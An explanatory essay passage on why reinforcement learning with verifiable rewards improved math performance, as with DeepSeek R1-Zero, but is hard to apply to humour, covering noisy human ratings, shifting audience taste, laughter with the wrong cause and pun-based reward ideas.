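If copying were the only obstacle, reinforcement learning should help wherever developers use it. It has helped a great deal in mathematics. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without first giving it worked solutions to copy. The reward depended on whether the final answer and the layout were correct. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other models have since scored higher, but R1-Zero is an unusually clear case because its improvement during that training can't have come from imitating better examples.

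Comedy has no answer key, as many math problems do. A program can compare a final answer to a math problem with the right one in a fraction of a second, and some programs can check every step of a formal proof.

Real laughter would be a better reward than a reward model's prediction, but it is slow to measure. Suppose that 55% of people prefer one joke to another. Reliably distinguishing this from an even split takes about 400 judgements, which give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. For 100,000 pairs of jokes, that would be 40 million judgements. Training can work with noisier rewards than this, because errors partly average out over many jokes, but collecting even one person's reaction to each joke is far slower than running a reward model.

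More listeners wouldn't remove the other difficulties. A valid proof is valid for everybody, however often they have read it, but Reddit users' taste in jokes was a poor guide to other people's. Jokes also get less funny with repetition, so the right reward depends on what the audience has already heard.

Laughter can also have the wrong cause. Viewers of *Nothing, Forever* laughed at Larry standing silently on stage, and a model rewarded for that laughter might learn to do the same. The problem is milder in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but a step-by-step proof checker would catch that.

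Developers could reward a model for distinguishing working puns from puns with one word changed, since whoever changed the word knows which is which. This would train the model directly on incongruity and resolution, where it now seems weakest, but it wouldn't teach the model which working puns are funny. GPT-4o's pun about the guitar and the machine gun would pass this test without being the funniest caption.

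The lack of a check is probably not the only obstacle. The *New Yorker* readers' ratings are about as good a measure of an audience's taste as anyone has collected, yet after training on them, Mistral-7B still usually lost to mediocre human captions. The model was small, but it may also have lacked knowledge that ratings can't supply, such as what couples argue about on a long drive.
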